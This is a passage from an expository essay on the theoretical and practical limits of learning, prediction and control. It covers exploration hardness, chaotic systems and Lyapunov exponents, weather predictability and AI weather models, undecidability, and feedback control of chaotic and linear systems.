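The exploring agent gets no information about the state except that both strings in an episode come from the same one, apart from any flip the agent made itself. Combining the two labels again cancels the state but leaves both sets of random reversals, so the result is wrong 48% of the time. If the reversals happen 49% of the time, the predictor is wrong 49.2% of the time and the explorer 49.98%, so the predictor's advantage over a coin is forty times the explorer's. Golowich and colleagues assume that the computing time for noisy parities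 rises faster than any power of the inverse of this advantage. Their full proof uses longer episodes, because an agent that acts at random already explores a two-step environment well. The proof shows that exploration can take longer than prediction by a factor as large as any chosen power of the problem's size.

They also prove that, in some environments, an agent cannot learn to earn reward efficiently even with a device that solves every such prediction problem for it. Every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same mixture of hidden states, so the agent has no informative prediction problem to give the device. Good prediction is enough in three special cases: when somebody else has already collected data from all parts of the environment, when the task has only one step, and when the dynamics are deterministic.

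*Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) proves that exploration without reward remains intractable in a related class of environments even with restarts, under an assumption from lattice cryptography. Learning would be much easier if the learner could choose the strings. Submitting a string with a single 1 would show, apart from noise, whether that position is in the secret, and 15 repetitions for each of a hundred positions would be enough. Prior knowledge would also help, since a learner who knows that the secret has only three positions has 161,700 candidates to consider instead of 10³⁰.

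But not every kind of prior knowledge is useful. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) describes an earlier result about agents that have d features and know that some weighted sum of them gives the expected reward under the best policy. The computing time these agents need can still grow exponentially in the fourth root of d or of H, whichever is smaller, if a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic puzzles is true.

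### A chain that weakens every push

In the next example, the agent lacks only one bit of information, and the environment has no hidden state or secret code. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, study linear systems, in which each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the present values, the agent's input and a random disturbance. Engineers use these systems as the standard simple model of control.

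One example is a chain of n variables in which the agent can directly push only the last. Each variable passes a fraction μ of its value to the one before it, until the push reaches the first variable. The agent must stabilise this first variable, which is subject to random disturbances and never returns to zero by itself. The only unknown is whether a positive push at the end of the chain raises or lowers the first variable. A controller that assumes the wrong sign for this effect cannot stabilise the system.

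With μ = ½ and ten variables, a push is only 1/1,024 of its original size when it arrives, while the disturbances there have a typical size of 1. To choose a working controller with a chance of failure of at most p, the agent needs at least

½ · (1/μ)^(2n−2) · ((1−μ)/μ)² · ln(1/(3p))

observations, if its pushes also have a typical size of 1. For p = 5% this comes to about 240 observations for five variables, 250,000 for ten and 260 billion for twenty. At one observation per second, the last figure is over 8,000 years.

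A stronger push would reveal the sign sooner. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) describes a similar class of systems in which the agent can use either ordinary inputs and exponentially many observations, or exponentially large inputs and few observations. Another solution is to add inputs at more points along the chain. In the formula, n is actually the number of steps before the agent's inputs can influence every variable. Tsiamis and colleagues show that the agent can learn efficiently if this number grows only as the logarithm of the number of variables.

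Their proof works only if the disturbances miss most of the chain, and they asked whether the problem would disappear if disturbances reached every variable and so revealed how the variables were connected. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) shows that the problem can remain, by describing systems that are easy to identify but still take exponentially many observations to stabilise. One possible reason is that two systems with almost the same parameters may need incompatible controllers, so an estimate that is accurate by ordinary standards may not be accurate enough for choosing a controller.

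The opposite kind of chain is also hard. If each variable adds up all the past values of the one before it, small disturbances grow as they travel along the chain. An agent must disturb the system to learn about it, and the growing disturbances worsen its performance. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that the performance lost by learning to control such a chain while operating it can also be exponential in the chain's length.

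### Traps

So far, an agent that failed has lost only time or some reward. A *trap* is a state that the agent can never leave and from which it can no longer achieve its goal. The bad track of a lock is a trap only until the episode ends and the environment resets, but most real situations have no such reset.

Suppose the maintenance robot finds two unmarked switches. One restarts the machine and the other permanently burns out its motor. An agent that knows which is which always succeeds. If the robot presses the left switch with probability q, it succeeds with probability q when the left switch is the restart switch and 1 − q when the right one is. In one of these two cases it succeeds at most half the time, however intelligent it is, because it can only tell the switches apart by pressing one, which may destroy the machine. If it must get past twelve such pairs in a row, its worst-case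 chance of success is at most one in 4,096.

An agent that avoids a potentially destructive action prevents the damage but doesn't learn whether the action was safe. For example, suppose a machine will earn 1 a day for 100 days, and an untested setting is equally likely to double its output or destroy the machine immediately. An agent that knows what the setting does earns 200 in the good case and 100 in the bad one, an average of 150. An agent that doesn't know averages 100 whether or not it tries the setting, a third less than the agent that knows.

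Spare copies of the machine remove most of this loss. With a thousand identical machines, the agent can test the setting on one and then treat the rest correctly, which raises the average to 149.95 per machine. The agent could also learn the setting from a wiring diagram, from a scorch mark beside the switch, or by watching somebody else press it. If a trap exists in only one copy and gives no warning, the agent has to know the answer before it acts.

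### Whether real environments are kinder

A common objection is that these environments are contrived. Liu and colleagues call the hard cases of partial observability pathological, and point out that learning systems have succeeded at poker, StarCraft and some robotic tasks, which all involve hidden information. Golowich and colleagues describe a similar gap between theory and practice in prediction. Theorists have proved that standard assumptions do not make even fairly simple neural networks easy to learn, yet in practice such networks learn to recognise speech and predict the shapes of proteins. Real data evidently have helpful structure that the proofs leave out, and nobody has described it precisely.

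The objection is right that the proofs use particular families of environments, but most environments within each family are hard. A silent lock is hard to open for almost every code, and learning noisy parities is assumed to be hard when the secret is chosen at random. An agent that meets one of these environments is therefore likely to fail.

People also build such environments on purpose. A well-designed login page never shows which character of a password was wrong, because that would let an attacker guess the password one character at a time. It may also block the account after a few attempts, which adds a trap. Encryption works only if an observer with plenty of data cannot compute the key. Someone who plans to cheat on the last and largest payment of a contract has every reason to behave exactly like an honest partner until then. If he does, his conduct carries no information about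 his intention, so α is zero until it is too late to matter.

Some natural systems are also hard to learn, though nobody designed them to be. A vehicle's position is the sum of its past speeds, and its speed is the sum of its past accelerations, so it forms a short amplifying chain. Chains of two or three links cause engineers little trouble, and the exponential difficulty appears only in long chains with few points of control.

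The lower bounds also assume that the agent cannot avoid the hard component. An agent that needs a password can ask the owner, request a new one or find where it is written down, and a client who doubts a partner can pay in small instalments or call the partner's previous customers. A hard component therefore limits an agent only on goals that it cannot reach without mastering that component. Many goals can be reached in other ways, but there is no other way to read an encrypted disk whose owner died without leaving a copy of the key.

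## Why prediction fails even when the rules are known

Pinball and the doubling map both follow simple, known rules, but a small error in measuring the starting state soon grows large enough to ruin any forecast. The faster the error grows, the sooner the forecast fails.

### How fast an error grows

Take two copies of a system that follow the same rules from almost the same starting state. In some systems the copies come together, like two pendulums that friction brings to rest at the same point. In others they separate. The *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, is the average exponential rate at which they separate while the gap between them is still tiny. After time t, a starting gap of ε has grown to about

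ε · e^(λt)

A system with several variables has several exponents, one for each independent direction in which the copies can differ, and the largest eventually dominates. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeat the textbook definition that a system is *chaotic* if at least one exponent is positive and the system stays within a bounded range. The second condition excludes cases such as two bank accounts that earn 5% interest and start a cent apart. The gap grows exponentially, but it stays the same tiny share of the balance, so the accounts are easy to forecast. In a chaotic system, the gap soon becomes as large as the range.

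Suppose a forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerated size δ. Setting ε · e^(λT) equal to δ and solving for T gives

T = (1/λ) · ln(δ/ε)

If δ is about as large as the system's ordinary variation, T is the prediction horizon. T depends on the logarithm of the starting error ε, so each tenfold improvement in measurement adds only about 2.3/λ to the horizon. Researchers often measure the length of forecasts in *Lyapunov times*, where one Lyapunov time is 1/λ, the time it takes an error to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

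Errors in the rules have a similar effect. *Learning to Predict Chaos* (2025) uses the same formula for a learned model, with ε as the model's error in a single step. Errors from later steps matter less because they have less time to grow. If errors double at each step and the model adds a new error of size ε every time, the total is about twice what the first error alone would produce, so all the later errors together shorten the forecast by about one step.

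### Thirty steps of a simple map

The rule x → 4x(1 − x) turns any number between 0 and 1 into a number in the same range. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. In one step, a small error roughly quadruples when x is near 0 and almost disappears when x is near 0.5. On average it doubles, because the rule is equivalent to the doubling map. If x = sin²(πθ), then 4x(1 − x) = sin²(2πθ), so each step doubles θ. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

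The number 0.75 makes a convenient test because the rule leaves it unchanged. Suppose a forecaster measures 0.75, but the true value is 0.7500000001.

| Step | Forecast | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.7500000001 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.7500001 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.7501 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.849 |
| 31 | 0.75 | 0.514 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.999 |
| 33 | 0.75 | 0.003 |

The forecast looks excellent for twenty steps but is worthless by step 33. With ε = 10⁻¹⁰ and a tolerated error of 0.1, the formula gives a consistent horizon of ln(10⁹)/ln 2, or about 30 steps. Each further decimal place of precision adds ln 10/ln 2, or about 3.3 steps. A measurement as precise as the best atomic clocks, about eighteen digits, would give a horizon of about 56 steps.

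The forecaster can still predict how often the values fall in a given range. For almost every starting number, the sequence spends about 20% of its time below 0.1, 20% above 0.9, and only 6% between 0.45 and 0.55. Its long-run average is 0.5. A bet that the value at step 1,000 will be below 0.1 therefore wins about one time in five. Doing better would require knowing the starting number to about 300 decimal places.

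### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts published a calculation by Jeffrey Heninger that applies this reasoning to a simplified game of pinball. A ball moves without friction on a flat board and bounces between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of R = 2 cm and is at least L = 5 cm from the next.

Suppose two possible paths of the ball are parallel, a tiny distance db apart, and hit the same disk of radius R. Because the disk is curved, the paths meet its surface at points where the tilt differs by a small angle dθ. This angle satisfies db = R cos θ · dθ, where θ is the angle at which the ball strikes. Reflection doubles the difference, so the paths leave at an angle of 2dθ to each other. After travelling L = 5 cm to the next disk, they are at least 2L · dθ apart, which is at least (2L/R) · db. With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so the uncertainty grows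 at least fivefold with each bounce.

An uncertainty the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in twelve bounces. Two paths that began that far apart are then 2.4 cm apart, which is more than the radius of a disk, so if one leads to the center of the next disk, the other misses it. Heninger concludes that nobody can predict the ball's path for more than twelve bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from positioning the ball more precisely than the width of an atom.

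This argument overstates the effect of quantum uncertainty on an object as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at one meter per second, the uncertainty principle would allow a precision of about 10⁻¹⁷ m. That is ten million times finer than an atom, but it would extend the forecast by only ten bounces. The vibration of atoms in the disks would spoil the forecast long before quantum uncertainty did. The exact number of predictable bounces is therefore debatable, but no plausible correction makes it large.

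The ball's speed, by contrast, never changes in this game because the collisions conserve energy. A forecaster who has no idea where the ball will be after fifty bounces can still predict its speed exactly.

### Why better weather measurements help less and less

A forecaster could in theory predict the map or the pinball as far ahead as desired by measuring its starting state precisely enough. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there is a finite limit to how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted, and that better measurements cannot extend it.

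His argument rests on air moving on many scales at once. A gust lasts seconds, a thunderstorm about an hour and a cyclone several days. Errors in small motions grow faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to the next larger scale. Observing finer details therefore extends the forecast only by the short time that errors take to spread from those details to the next scale.

For illustration, suppose errors need five days to spread from cyclones to the whole pattern of global weather. In a standard theory of turbulence, the time needed at each scale is proportional to the size of the motion raised to the power of two thirds, so it falls by 37% whenever the size halves. If forecasters could observe ever smaller motions, the length of a useful forecast in days would be

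5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + 0.79 + … = 13.5

The first five terms add up to 12.2 days, and all the finer scales together, down to the smallest eddy, would add only 1.3 days more.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, instead trace the usual estimate of two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Lorenz's own 1969 model was a poor basis for an exact figure because it left out important processes, including friction, a criticism he later accepted. More recent simulations support a similar or slightly longer limit. One study found that reducing today's measurement errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts to about 15 days outside the tropics. In simulations that compare two almost identical atmospheres, the differences stop growing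 after about 17 days at middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

These limits apply to predicting the weather on a particular day. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given date next spring, but past records give a good estimate of how many rainy days that month will have.

### AI weather models and the two-week limit

Since 2022, neural networks trained on about forty years of past weather have overtaken the best physics-based models on many standard measures of accuracy, at least for forecasts of up to ten days. Some researchers have used them to question the two-week limit on weather prediction.

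Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, from a standard estimate of the atmosphere's state, compared the result with the actual weather, and calculated which small changes to the starting state would reduce the error. They then made those changes and repeated the process many times. For 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In another 61 cases, they adjusted the starting state to fit the following 32 days. The resulting runs stayed above the usual threshold for a useful forecast until day 27.5 and remained measurably better than the unadjusted runs until day 33.

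The method needs to know the weather it is supposed to predict, so these runs are not forecasts. Similarly, someone who has recorded the first thirty values of the map 4x(1 − x) can work backward to a very precise starting number and then reproduce all thirty. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this limitation and call their result an existence proof. They leave open whether anyone could find such starting states in time to use them.

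The result shows that GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere's large-scale patterns for about a month from a suitable starting state. But part of the adjustment to the starting state probably compensated for GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by only 21% at best, after four days.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) offers the interpretation that the two-week limit applies to forecasts of everything in the atmosphere. Slow patterns, such as planet-sized waves and conditions in the stratosphere, depend on the starting state for longer, so a forecast of those patterns alone can extend further ahead. This is plausible and agrees with Lorenz's picture, in which small scales change quickly and large ones slowly, but it does not mean that a reconstruction counts as a forecast.

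### The missing butterfly effect

A more serious problem is that AI weather models may not be usable for measuring the limit at all. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that tiny errors in such models do not grow as fast at first as they do in physics-based models. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, confirmed this and looked for the cause.

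The first experiment used a simple mathematical model of the atmosphere, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but did not reproduce the rapid growth of small errors. Its Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast such errors grow, was about eight times smaller than the true one. Another network with the same design, trained on all the variables at every time step, reproduced the rapid growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

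They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, whose four versions advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. In the 24-hour version, small errors grow slowly and forecasts are useful for 9.3 days. In the 1-hour version, the growth of small errors is much closer to that in physics-based models, and forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. Some of this loss may simply come from the 1-hour version taking 24 times as many steps and adding a new error at each one.

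Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that AI models forecast so well partly because their training data leave out small, fast motions. The models learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems, but not how the motions amplify errors. If this is right, the slow growth of errors in an AI model is not evidence that errors grow slowly in the real atmosphere. Only accurate forecasts made in advance would show that weather can be predicted further ahead than Lorenz's argument implies.

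The models in these tests mostly produce a single forecast, but newer ones generate a range of possible outcomes. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, ran four such models 50 times each from the same date in June 2021. In all four, the differences between runs spread from small to large scales, as they should, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth of small differences poorly. The evidence for this failure is thin because, at a scale of about 400 km, three of the four models started with differences that were already as large as they could get, so there was no growth to observe. Only NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with physical equations, started with small differences at that scale, and those did not grow as expected.

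### Predicting the seasons without predicting the weather

Some AI models can run far beyond the two-week limit and still produce realistic weather, although not the weather that occurs. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine models for two simulated years. Several produced impossible values or lost the seasonal cycle, but two others, Aurora and SFNO, followed the real cycle closely throughout.

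Aurora's seasons came from the date it was given, not from the starting state. When Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora the weather of January 1 but set the date to June 1, its temperatures moved to June values within days. A version trained without the date ran stably but had no seasons. A forecaster can predict that July will be warmer than January in Europe without measuring today's weather, because the seasons depend on the Earth's orbit, which is predictable for millions of years.

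Forecasts for the coming weeks and months fall in between. They usually predict how far a week or month will differ from its average, and they depend on slow influences such as ocean temperatures. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes a model trained on more than 10,000 years of weather generated by another AI model. The model makes such a forecast in a single step instead of hundreds, with about the same skill as the established system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

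### How far machine learning forecasts chaos

Simulated systems allow a cleaner test, because researchers know the exact rules and can calculate the Lyapunov exponent. *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (Gilpin, 2023) tested 24 forecasting methods on 135 such systems, each with a few variables. The methods had to learn each system from a record of its past behavior, without its equations.

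The best methods made accurate forecasts for 14 Lyapunov times on average, and one method's forecasts of the Mackey-Glass equation stayed accurate for about 22. A well-known forecasting competition in 1991 had aimed for about one Lyapunov time, and forecasts typically lasted about five before large neural networks became common. The most successful methods were general-purpose networks rather than ones designed for physics, although the specialised methods did better when data or computing power was scarce.

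Gilpin describes these results as well beyond typical prediction horizons, but they are consistent with the formula. Over 14 Lyapunov times, an error grows by a factor of about 1.2 million, so a forecast can last that long if the combined error in the starting state and the model is less than about a millionth of the tolerated error. Simulated data make such small errors possible because they contain no noise and are accurate to many decimal places.

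Measurements of real systems are rarely so precise. If the starting state is known to within 1% of the system's range, the formula allows at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 Lyapunov times before the error fills that range. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) gives three to five Lyapunov times as the usual practical limit for predicting chaotic systems, which corresponds to starting errors of between 5% and 0.7%. Random disturbances throughout the system's evolution lower the limit further, so Durstewitz and colleagues advise readers to distrust any claim to forecast a noisy chaotic system more than one Lyapunov time ahead.

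The amount of data also matters. *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2024) tested Chronos, a large network trained on many kinds of data but not on chaotic systems. Chronos had to forecast each system from 512 measurements of one variable, covering about 17 Lyapunov times. Its forecasts were accurate for up to about one Lyapunov time, roughly as good as those of most networks trained specifically on the same few measurements. It often worked by finding an earlier stretch that resembled the latest measurements and copying what came next.

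Training a network on other chaotic systems can improve its forecasts of a new one. In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained a network on 20,000 artificial chaotic systems and tested it on about 9,300 systems that were not in the training set. Its short-term forecasts were more accurate than those of Chronos, even after they trained Chronos further on the same 20,000 systems. Training on many systems can evidently replace some of the data that a forecaster would otherwise need about a new one, but it does not reduce the error in the starting measurement.

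Researchers disagree about whether such networks get the long-run behavior right. Zhang and Gilpin found that large versions of Chronos preserved a system's overall shape and statistics even after their exact forecasts failed. Durstewitz and colleagues object that copying leads to endless near-repetition, whereas a chaotic system never repeats exactly. In their longer tests of 10,000 steps, DynaMix, which members of the same team developed, was the only general-purpose network that kept the right long-run behavior. The two findings are compatible, because a copied stretch can have the right statistics for a while and later turn into a loop.

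### True randomness

In a chaotic system with exact rules, measuring the starting state to more digits always extends the forecast, but when an event is truly random, there is nothing more to measure that would improve the forecast. Quantum mechanics gives the probability that a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour, but as far as physicists know, nothing about the atom determines when it will decay.

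Randomness also limits how much good measurements can help in a chaotic system. Suppose each step of the map 4x(1 − x) also shifts the value by a random amount of about 0.0001. These shifts double at each step like any other error, so they reach 0.1 after about ten steps. Knowing the starting number to a hundred decimal places would not extend the forecast.

Random events can be predictable in total when there are many of them. Out of a million radioactive atoms, about 500,000 will be left after one half-life, and the actual number will usually be within 1,000 of that, though a forecaster can't tell which atoms will survive.

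### Systems with no known shortcut

A forecast is useful only if it arrives before the event. For some systems, a formula gives the distant future directly. The map 4x(1 − x) is one of them, because its value after t steps is

sin²(2^t · arcsin √x₀)

where x₀ is the starting number. Anyone can use this formula to find the millionth value without calculating the 999,999 before it, although the starting number must be known to about 300,000 decimal places. A system can therefore be chaotic and still have a shortcut.

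Other systems can start from an exactly known state but still have no known shortcut for predicting them. In Rule 30, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram studied in the 1980s, each cell in a row is black or white. At every step, a cell turns black if its left neighbor was black and both the cell and its right neighbor were white. It also turns black if its left neighbor was white and at least one of the other two was black. Otherwise it turns white. These rules are simple, and if the first row contains a single black cell, there is no measurement error. Yet the only known way to find the color of the middle cell after a billion steps is essentially to work through the steps.

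Wolfram calls a system *computationally irreducible* if there is no shortcut for predicting its behavior and a forecaster has to run every step. Rule 30 is conjectured to be irreducible, but nobody has proved it. Irreducibility is a weaker obstacle than chaos, because a forecaster with a faster computer can run the same steps ahead of time. It becomes a real limit when the system runs as fast as any computer available to the forecaster or has too many parts to simulate.

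Averages may again be easier to predict. In every calculation so far, black and white cells occur about equally often in the middle column of Rule 30, though nobody has proved that this continues forever.

### Questions that no method can answer

Even an exact starting state and unlimited computing time are not always enough to predict what a system will do. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can decide, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running a program for a year may show that it stops, but if it is still running, it might stop later or never.

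Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 that simple mechanical systems can have the same property. He described systems that imitate a computer, such as a single particle moving through a suitably shaped force field. The digits of the particle's position represent the computer's memory, and each stage of its motion changes them as one step of a program would. The particle enters a certain region if and only if the program eventually stops. No method can predict whether this will happen for every starting position, even if the position is known exactly.

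The result concerns the particle's eventual behavior, so a forecaster can still calculate where the particle will be after a million steps by simulating its motion that far. Moore's construction also needs perfect precision, since the slightest disturbance would scramble the digits that serve as memory. It is therefore better evidence about the limits of mathematics than about the limits of prediction in engineering. Even in such a system, some facts are easy to predict, such as that the particle's total energy will stay constant forever if the force field doesn't change.

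In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) tries to combine undecidability with chaos, arguing that no agent can calculate, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead its own predictions will remain accurate. The argument is only a sketch and does not show in detail how a chaotic system would encode Turing's problem. It also rules out only a single method that works for all chaotic environments. In particular cases, such as the map or the pinball, one line of arithmetic gives the prediction horizon.

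### Predicting someone who is predicting you

Unlike the weather, people react to forecasts of their behavior. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that in some games, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other, however long they play.

Foster and Young's example is based on matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. In their version, each player's winnings also include a small fixed amount, chosen at random before the game, that the opponent cannot see. The two play repeatedly, and each uses the opponent's past moves to predict the next one, then chooses the best reply.

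Suppose both players could predict correctly. The first would choose the same side as the second, and the second would choose the opposite side from the first. They cannot both succeed, so at least one must predict wrongly. Choosing at random would avoid this problem, but a rational player does so only if heads and tails look exactly equally good. The small hidden amounts make an exact tie almost impossible. Each player therefore nearly always has a definite choice, and a prediction of "fifty-fifty" is wrong as well. Foster and Young prove that substantial errors keep occurring in a fixed share of rounds, whatever method the players use to learn.

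Prediction is difficult here because each player's move gives the other new information, which can change the behavior the first player was trying to predict. More intelligence does not help, because both players already reason perfectly. The proof assumes that the players learn only from each other's moves, so a spy who discovered the hidden amounts might do better.

The failure of prediction also depends on the conflict between the players. When people benefit from doing the same thing, predictions can be self-fulfilling. Drivers keep to the right because they expect everyone else to, which makes their behavior easy to predict. Even in ordinary matching pennies, a player can ensure winning half the rounds on average by tossing a fair coin to choose each move, no matter how clever the opponent is.

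## Acting well without predicting far ahead

An agent that acts on an unpredictable physical system can often succeed without a long-range forecast, because it can watch for errors and correct them as they appear. Suppose a driver on a straight road closes her eyes while the car points one degree off course. At 25 meters per second, she drifts sideways by 44 cm every second and soon leaves her lane. With her eyes open, she can drive for hours, although she cannot predict the gusts and bumps. She only has to foresee what the car will do before her next correction.

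### Holding a chaotic system in place

The chaotic map 4x(1 − x) is one case of the rule x → rx(1 − x). Suppose an agent can adjust r slightly at each step, starting from 4, and wants to keep the value at 0.75, which the rule leaves unchanged when r is exactly 4. If nobody intervenes, a small deviation d becomes about −2d at the next step, so it doubles and switches sides. Raising r by Δr adds 0.75 × 0.25 × Δr, or 0.1875Δr, to the next value. The agent therefore cancels the deviation if

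0.1875Δr = 2d, and so Δr ≈ 10.7d

If the value is 0.751, for example, the agent raises r to 4.0107, and the next value is 0.74999. Without the correction, the deviation of 0.001 would grow to about 0.2 in eight steps.

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) introduced this method. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many unstable cycles, and it would repeat any one of them forever if it started exactly on that cycle and nothing disturbed it. The map 4x(1 − x), for example, can stay at 0.75, alternate between about 0.345 and 0.905, or follow a longer cycle. An agent can pick whichever cycle suits it best and hold the system there with small corrections. Ott and colleagues regard this as an advantage of chaos, because in a system that always settles into the same stable cycle, a small adjustment only shifts that cycle slightly.

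The agent has to wait until the system comes close to the chosen cycle by itself. If the agent may change r by at most 0.01, it can cancel deviations of up to about 0.0009. The map is that close to 0.75 about 0.14% of the time, in visits that last two steps on average, so the agent waits about 1,450 steps for the first visit. Allowing changes ten times as large cuts the wait to about a tenth. The agent can also shorten the wait by using the map's sensitivity, since a nudge of 0.001 changes the value by 0.1 or more about seven steps later. But it would need to measure the value precisely to know which nudge leads to 0.75.

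The method still works when there are small random disturbances. If a disturbance shifts the value by about 0.0001 at each step, nobody can forecast the uncontrolled map for more than about ten steps. An agent that corrects every step can still keep the value within about 0.0001 of 0.75 indefinitely, with changes to r of about 0.001. Measurement errors do not build up either, because the agent measures again at every step. If it misreads the value by 0.0001, it misses its target by 0.0002 at the next step. Ott and colleagues found that an occasional large disturbance can push the system too far away for the agent to correct, and the agent then has to wait for it to return.

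The agent needs to know only three numbers: the target value, the factor by which deviations from it grow, and the effect of changing r. Ott and colleagues explain how to estimate these numbers from recorded measurements, without the system's equations. Later in 1990, physicists used the method to hold a chaotic laboratory system in either of two cycles and switch between them at will. This result is consistent with the theorem that general agents need an accurate model, because holding one cycle is a single narrow goal.

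### Steering simulated weather

The sensitivity that limits weather forecasts could also let small interventions change the weather. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested this idea on a three-variable model that Edward Lorenz published in 1963. The model's path loops around one of two butterfly-like wings and switches between them at irregular times. They tried to keep it in one wing.

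The model stood in for the real atmosphere, and the controller received only noisy measurements, one set every eight time steps. The controller used these to make three slightly different forecasts. If any forecast showed a switch, the controller nudged the system at each step until the next measurement. It based the direction of the nudge on the difference between a forecast that switched and one that didn't. Nudges about 3% as large as the typical measurement error were enough. In successful runs, the system completed over a hundred loops without switching, although the controller never forecast more than about four loops ahead.

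Feedback removed the need to predict a hundred loops ahead, but the controller still had to predict three or four. Nudges in random directions were ineffective, and forecasts shorter than 2.5 loops rarely worked, probably because a switch takes about 2.3 loops to develop.

Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2022), in *Control Simulation Experiments of Extreme Events with the Lorenz-96 Model*, moved on to a model with 40 variables arranged around a circle of latitude, in which errors double about every two days. They defined an extreme event as a value high enough to occur only about twice a year, and tried to prevent such events for a simulated century. They prevented nearly all of them when they used forecasts of four days or more and nudges at least about half as large as the controller's error in estimating the present state. Longer forecasts triggered more alarms, so the nudges used more energy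 in total, with little further benefit.

Nudging only the variable where the forecast showed an extreme prevented more than 60% of events, compared with about 20% for a variable chosen at random. Nudging that variable and its ten nearest neighbors worked as well as nudging all 40. The controller also worked well when it could observe only half the variables, but its success fell more clearly when it received measurements once a day instead of every six hours.

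In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to a detailed simulation of an idealised tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, the controller made 100 one-hour forecasts and chose where to remove water vapor from the lowest layer of air. The cyclone weakened in five of the six versions they tried, which differed in how narrowly they targeted the intervention. The most effective places were about 250 km from the storm's center. The area treated at any one time could be under 1,000 square kilometers, compared with about 100,000 for an earlier proposal to weaken cyclones by cooling the ocean.

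The intervention covered a small area, but it would mean cutting evaporation from the sea by 25–50% at places that change from hour to hour. Sawada and colleagues say they do not claim to show that cyclones are controllable. In all three studies, the controller also made its forecasts using exactly the same rules as the simulated weather, which no forecaster of the real atmosphere can do. Between 1962 and 1981, the United States tried to weaken real hurricanes by seeding them with silver iodide, but never confirmed a reliable effect.

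### How far ahead a controller must look

These controllers all looked only a short way ahead. For simpler systems, mathematicians can calculate how much worse an agent does as a result. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, studied linear systems in which the agent knows the rules and the exact values of the next k disturbances. The agent is penalized for deviating from its target and for the effort of correcting deviations.

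In a simple case, the deviation x changes by the agent's push u and a disturbance w, so the next deviation is x + u + w. The cost at each step is x² + u². If w₀ is the disturbance about to arrive, w₁ the one after it, and so on, the formula of Yu and colleagues gives the best push as

u = −0.618 × (x + w₀ + 0.382w₁ + 0.146w₂ + 0.056w₃ + …)

Each disturbance further ahead gets 0.382 times the weight of the one before it. The agent can wait to deal with distant disturbances because it will have time to correct for them later. If the disturbances are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average losses are as follows.

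| Disturbances known in advance | Average cost per step |
|---|---|
| None | 1.618 |
| 1 | 0.618 |
| 2 | 0.472 |
| 3 | 0.451 |
| All of them | 0.447 |

Knowing the next disturbance removes 85% of the avoidable cost, and knowing each one after that removes 85% of what remains. To keep the total excess cost below about 1, the agent needs to know the next four disturbances in a task of a thousand steps and the next eight in a task of a million.

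Yu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for every linear system of this kind that the agent can stabilise and whose deviations affect the cost. The necessary look-ahead grows with the logarithm of the task's length, even if an opponent chooses the disturbances, and for some systems no controller can manage with much less. In *model predictive control*, the agent plans for the next k steps, carries out only the first action, and then plans again. This simple method comes close to the best possible performance.

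The constant 0.382 depends on the system. If pushes are weak or heavily penalized, the agent corrects deviations slowly, and distant disturbances matter more. *Online Optimal Control with Linear Dynamics and Predictions* (Li, Chen and Li, 2019) found a similar exponential benefit from looking ahead at changing cost functions instead of disturbances. *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2021) points out that model predictive control relies mainly on near-term predictions, which helps when long-term ones are inaccurate.

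These results may not apply to systems with thresholds, or to tasks where early choices determine what is possible later. Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* studies which features of a decision problem limit the loss from planning only a short way ahead. A combination lock has no such feature. If the reward comes after the eighth move, an agent that looks only seven moves ahead cannot tell which symbol to enter first.

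### Planning less far with a poor model

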